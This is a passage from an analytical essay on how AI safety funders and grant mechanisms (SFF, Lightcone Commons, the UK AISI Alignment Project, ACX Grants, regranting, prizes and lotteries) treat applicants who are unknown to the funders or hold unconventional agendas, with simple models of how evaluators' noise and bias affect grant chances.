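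In practice, the tracks mattered mainly by adding groups of judges with their own tastes, rather than through their topics. The Freedom evaluators supplied all but $12,000 of the $1,014,000 that went to PIBBSS, the fellowship Ryan Kidd had urged to stay weird, and all of AI Safety Camp's $200,000. Both programs had been running for years, so the Freedom Track seems to have helped unusual agendas more than applicants without connections. The Fairness evaluators reached further outside the alignment community and were the only ones to fund a Cornell lab and the AI & Democracy Foundation, but they directed much less money.

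Matching pledges, a newer feature, probably favor people with connections. These pledges, like MIRI's, depend on money from other donors. They made up 28% of what SFF recommended in 2025, including nearly all of PIBBSS's grant. Applicants who agreed to a pledge got a boost in the algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to raise. SFF reasonably wanted to make groups less dependent on a single donor, but an outsider has fewer donors to ask and so may have to choose between giving up the boost and accepting a pledge they can't collect.

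### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, the 2026 platform that also runs on the S-Process, doesn't treat matching pledges specially or require a speculation grant. Applicants must describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, and give practical details. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, this takes a few minutes, and applicants can keep editing after they submit. Individuals and businesses can apply from almost anywhere, though the platform has great difficulty sending money to Russia and India. Terri Clark, who had to register a company to apply to SFF, could have applied here as an individual.

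By default, every donor and evaluator on the platform can see every application, so a stranger reaches many possible supporters with one form. A screening team reads and tags each application when it arrives, and evaluators then choose which ones to examine. This is a sensible response to the overload at SFF, but it means a stranger's application could go through a whole round without anyone but the screeners reading it.

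Lightcone Commons describes applications as optional, because evaluators can recommend any organization in the world. Strangers can apply easily, but people whom evaluators already know have an even easier route, since they can be recommended without applying.

Unconventional research agendas should do fairly well. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, promised "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations, so an agenda needs only one supporter with money to direct. Oliver Habryka, who founded the platform, selects some evaluators personally and donors bring in the others, so a donor with unusual tastes can add an evaluator whom Habryka would not have picked.

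By default, evaluators can see how the others rank projects, which may weaken this protection. Seeing those rankings could make their own more similar, as happened with the medical reviewers whom Lane and colleagues studied. The platform could avoid this by hiding rankings until each evaluator has submitted a first version.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. An evaluator who directs $500,000 earns $10,000, whether the money goes to one well-known organization or to fifty strangers who asked for $10,000 each. Checking the strangers takes far longer, so evaluators earn more for their time by making a few large grants. A flat payment for each application they assess from someone they don't know would weaken that incentive. Even with the current fee, evaluators may seek out small projects because they care about the results, and many did similar work elsewhere for less.

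Lightcone Commons has announced the grants from its first round, but a list of winners can't by itself show how strangers fared.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the main example of project review in this field. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute. It made 60 grants from a shortlist of 101, so at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted were funded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

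Staff drew up the shortlist using criteria that included innovation, feasibility, actionability and team capability. The innovation criterion should favor unusual ideas, but feasibility and actionability probably count against theory that may take ten years to produce results. Team capability allows an applicant's general reputation to count, though not necessarily their standing among alignment researchers. The institute hasn't said how it weighted the criteria.

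Shortlisted applicants worked with staff on their plans, their budgets and their explanations of how the research would help. This coaching helps outsiders, who can't ask a friend what the funder wants. It may also pull proposals toward the staff's views, as Max Harms's feedback did with Jared Glover's proposal for the Corrigibility Research Fund.

The institute highlights three grants to show the range of its funding. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford test a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of current methods. The third went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses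 and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

All three projects are new, but it is less clear that any is unorthodox. Bergemann and Morris use standard tools from economics, and there is no reason to think most economists would call the work misguided. Scientist AI goes against the AI industry's push toward agents and is the most likely of the three to meet resistance. But its founder is among the most famous people in AI, so reviewers had more than the plan to judge it by. These three are also showcase projects, so they are weak evidence about the other 57.

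The Alignment Project seems to have reached accomplished academics who don't post on LessWrong and whom reputation-based alignment funders might have missed. Project review should help outsiders like these the most, since their agendas are conventional. The Alignment Project was probably less useful to a talented person with no institution who needed $20,000 to try something out.

Applicants without connections also can't count on the program reopening. When the institute announced the awards, it planned to open another round in summer 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs.

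### Open calls and the cost of reading them

The Transformative AI Fund comes closest to replacing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for individuals with a new idea. EA Funds designed it to take applications all year, decide on them as they arrive, and make small grants to individuals and young organizations. Applicants don't need an introduction. Lowe Lundin leads the fund, which started with about a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money.

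The new fund's full-time staff should have more time for applicants they don't know than the LTFF's managers, most of whom had other jobs. But the new staff may be less willing to support strange theories. When Caleb Parikh closed the LTFF, he argued that full-time grantmakers struggle to become confident in overlooked ideas. If he is right, the new fund will be better for an outsider with a clear plan than for anyone whose argument takes months to understand.

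Reading strangers' applications takes a lot of time, as ACX Grants found. Scott Alexander's program supports projects in many fields, from kidney donation to AI, and received 654 applications in 2025. At half an hour each, a first look would take 327 hours, or nearly eight hours for each of the 42 grants, before anyone called a referee. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander told the unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas, some of which the program couldn't assess deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting. Applicants like these lose out in the simple model of an evaluator with no favorites, because the evaluator doesn't know enough about their work to be confident in it.

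About 100 people offered to evaluate or advise for the program, but Alexander's team didn't call on them because no grant clearly matched their expertise. Finding the right expert for an unusual proposal may be harder than finding more readers. Habryka was among the volunteers who assessed AI proposals, so an outsider with an alignment project could still be assessed by one of the field's usual evaluators, even when applying outside the usual funders.

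ACX Grants funded some eccentric work. Aaron Silverbook got $5,000 to have AI write about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, in case training on them makes future models better behaved. Alexander had suggested something similar as a joke. But he also reminded readers of Silverbook's earlier work in "mad dental science", so the program's strangest AI grant went to someone he already knew of. Adam Morris got $15,000 to train language models to report accurately on how they make decisions, though the conventional view is that they can't introspect. Morris had some evidence that they could, and a reader could assess it without knowing him.

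### Regrantors, nominations and prizes

Regranting lets one person fund a project before any committee has evaluated it. Manifund publishes its regrantors' largest grants for 2025. One regrantor gave $20,000 to a YouTube channel about progress studies and another $20,000 to a project on aligning AI with the interests of nonhumans. A different regrantor gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and $10,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, both well-known groups. Forethought, a research organization that SFF also funded that year, received the most from regrantors. Regrantors sometimes fund projects that other alignment funders would consider off topic, but much of their money goes to groups that already have other donors.

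Lightcone Commons also lets donors give "direct grantors" budgets to spend immediately, and Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within two weeks. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next main round also funds the project, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round gives nothing, the grantor usually has $10,000 less to spend, although donors can partly refund near misses.

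This arrangement helps a newcomer who needs money quickly, since the grantor bears the risk. It is less good for unconventional agendas, because grantors who predict the evaluators' choices are refunded and can keep making grants, while those who disagree with every evaluator eventually run out of money. A refund takes only one sympathetic evaluator with enough money, so the pressure toward consensus is milder than with a committee. A donor who wants independent grantors should refill their budgets whatever the evaluators decide in the main round.

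Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sensed a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022 and asked which mistakes to avoid this time. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that AI safety should have a kind of court to rule on allegations against people in the community. Grantmakers could then check an applicant's honesty without a mutual friend, but only if somebody had already brought a case, so a complete stranger would have no record to check.

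Under nomination, by contrast, experts decide whose applications a funder will consider. FAR.AI's nomination program ran on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and the four grantees on its *Grantmaking* page all work at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich). Their projects include protecting models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and automated attacks on models to find weaknesses. Most academic machine-learning reviewers would consider these topics sensible. Nomination can evidently reach people outside the LessWrong circle if the nominators know academics, but these grants show no sign of protecting unusual agendas. The page also promises open calls, though this may be out of date, since it still calls Coefficient Giving by its old name, Open Philanthropy.

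Researchers don't have to apply for prizes that reward finished work. By the end of September 2026, Harms had awarded $75,000 to about two dozen researchers for work on corrigibility, and planned more than $60,000 in further prizes for December. He invites anyone to email him about work he should know of, so a stranger can win with a good paper. But researchers have to do the work first, without pay from the funder, so prizes suit professors and people with savings better than someone who would have to quit a job.

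### Lotteries

A partial lottery gives some strangers a chance without requiring evaluators to rank them precisely. Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way for over a decade. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed its applicants for a 2020 study and found that 63% thought a lottery acceptable for these grants, while 25% did not. Only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant, and people who had won were more supportive. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how much time they spent on their proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only between proposals that its panels can't separate.

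This is evidence that researchers will tolerate a lottery for exploratory work, but it is weak evidence about whether the winners do better research. Shahar Avin's computer model supported lotteries, but the scientists in it were all equally skilled. Lotteries look less promising in the simple model of an evaluator with no favorites. If a funder puts the most promising 18% of outsiders into a draw and funds half of them, an excellent outsider, with a quality of 2, has a 60% chance of entering the draw and so a 30% chance of a grant. If the funder instead gave the same number of grants to the outsiders with the highest estimates, that person's chance would be 40%, and the average quality of the funded outsiders would be 1.0 instead of 0.8. The lottery does worse because even noisy estimates contain some information, and the draw ignores the differences between the estimates of those who enter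 it.

A lottery can give an excellent outsider a better chance than ranking when evaluators are biased. If they mark the outsider down by two units because they dislike the agenda, the outsider's chance falls to about 5.5% under ranking and 7% under the lottery. The lottery gives the better chance once the penalty exceeds about 1.2 units, which is a large bias given that only about 2% of applicants have a quality of 2 or more. A funder that expects a moderate bias would do better to spend money on a second reader from a different school of thought. A lottery makes more sense if the funder can't afford to have applications read properly, or wants to learn how good its judgment is by tracking applicants it accepted and rejected at random.

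### AI screening and the next donors

Funders have begun to use AI to handle the number of applications. Evaluators in SFF's 2026 round had AI summaries and a tool that suggested improvements to their notes. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators AI tools and a generous budget for using them, without a fixed scoring scheme. Faster reading could help outsiders a great deal, because much of their disadvantage comes from the hours it takes to assess someone unfamiliar. But an AI system might also favor names that appear often in its training data. A funder can easily check this by repeating Huber and colleagues' experiment with the system in place of human reviewers.

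Harms found that applicants use AI too. A polished plan is weaker evidence of ability when anyone can produce one. In the simple model, if AI-written proposals raised the error in judging outsiders from 1.5 to 2, an excellent outsider's chance of a grant would fall from 20% to 7%, while insiders whose work evaluators had read for years would be unaffected. Ability is harder to fake in a trial task, an interview or a small first grant than in a proposal, so these should become more important for applicants whom evaluators don't know.

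The amount of money available may also change quickly. In September 2026 Stan wrote that the next wave of funding, which she estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. Some AI company money already reaches applicants without connections through the Alignment Project, which reviews project proposals and got £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI. Employees who become donors may choose differently. Many will be busy and know little about the field. Lightcone Commons recommends about 10 hours of reading for donors who don't yet trust any of its evaluators, and about 50 for those who want to choose projects themselves. Most of these new donors will probably follow an evaluator with a good reputation. Even if there is much more money, applicants unknown to that evaluator will need another way to get noticed.

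The new money may not last, either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%. Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth is also tied to AI. If so, most of the field's large donors could become poorer at once. Funders would then have to raise their bar for grants, as the LTFF did when its money ran short, and outsiders would lose a far larger share of their chances than insiders would.
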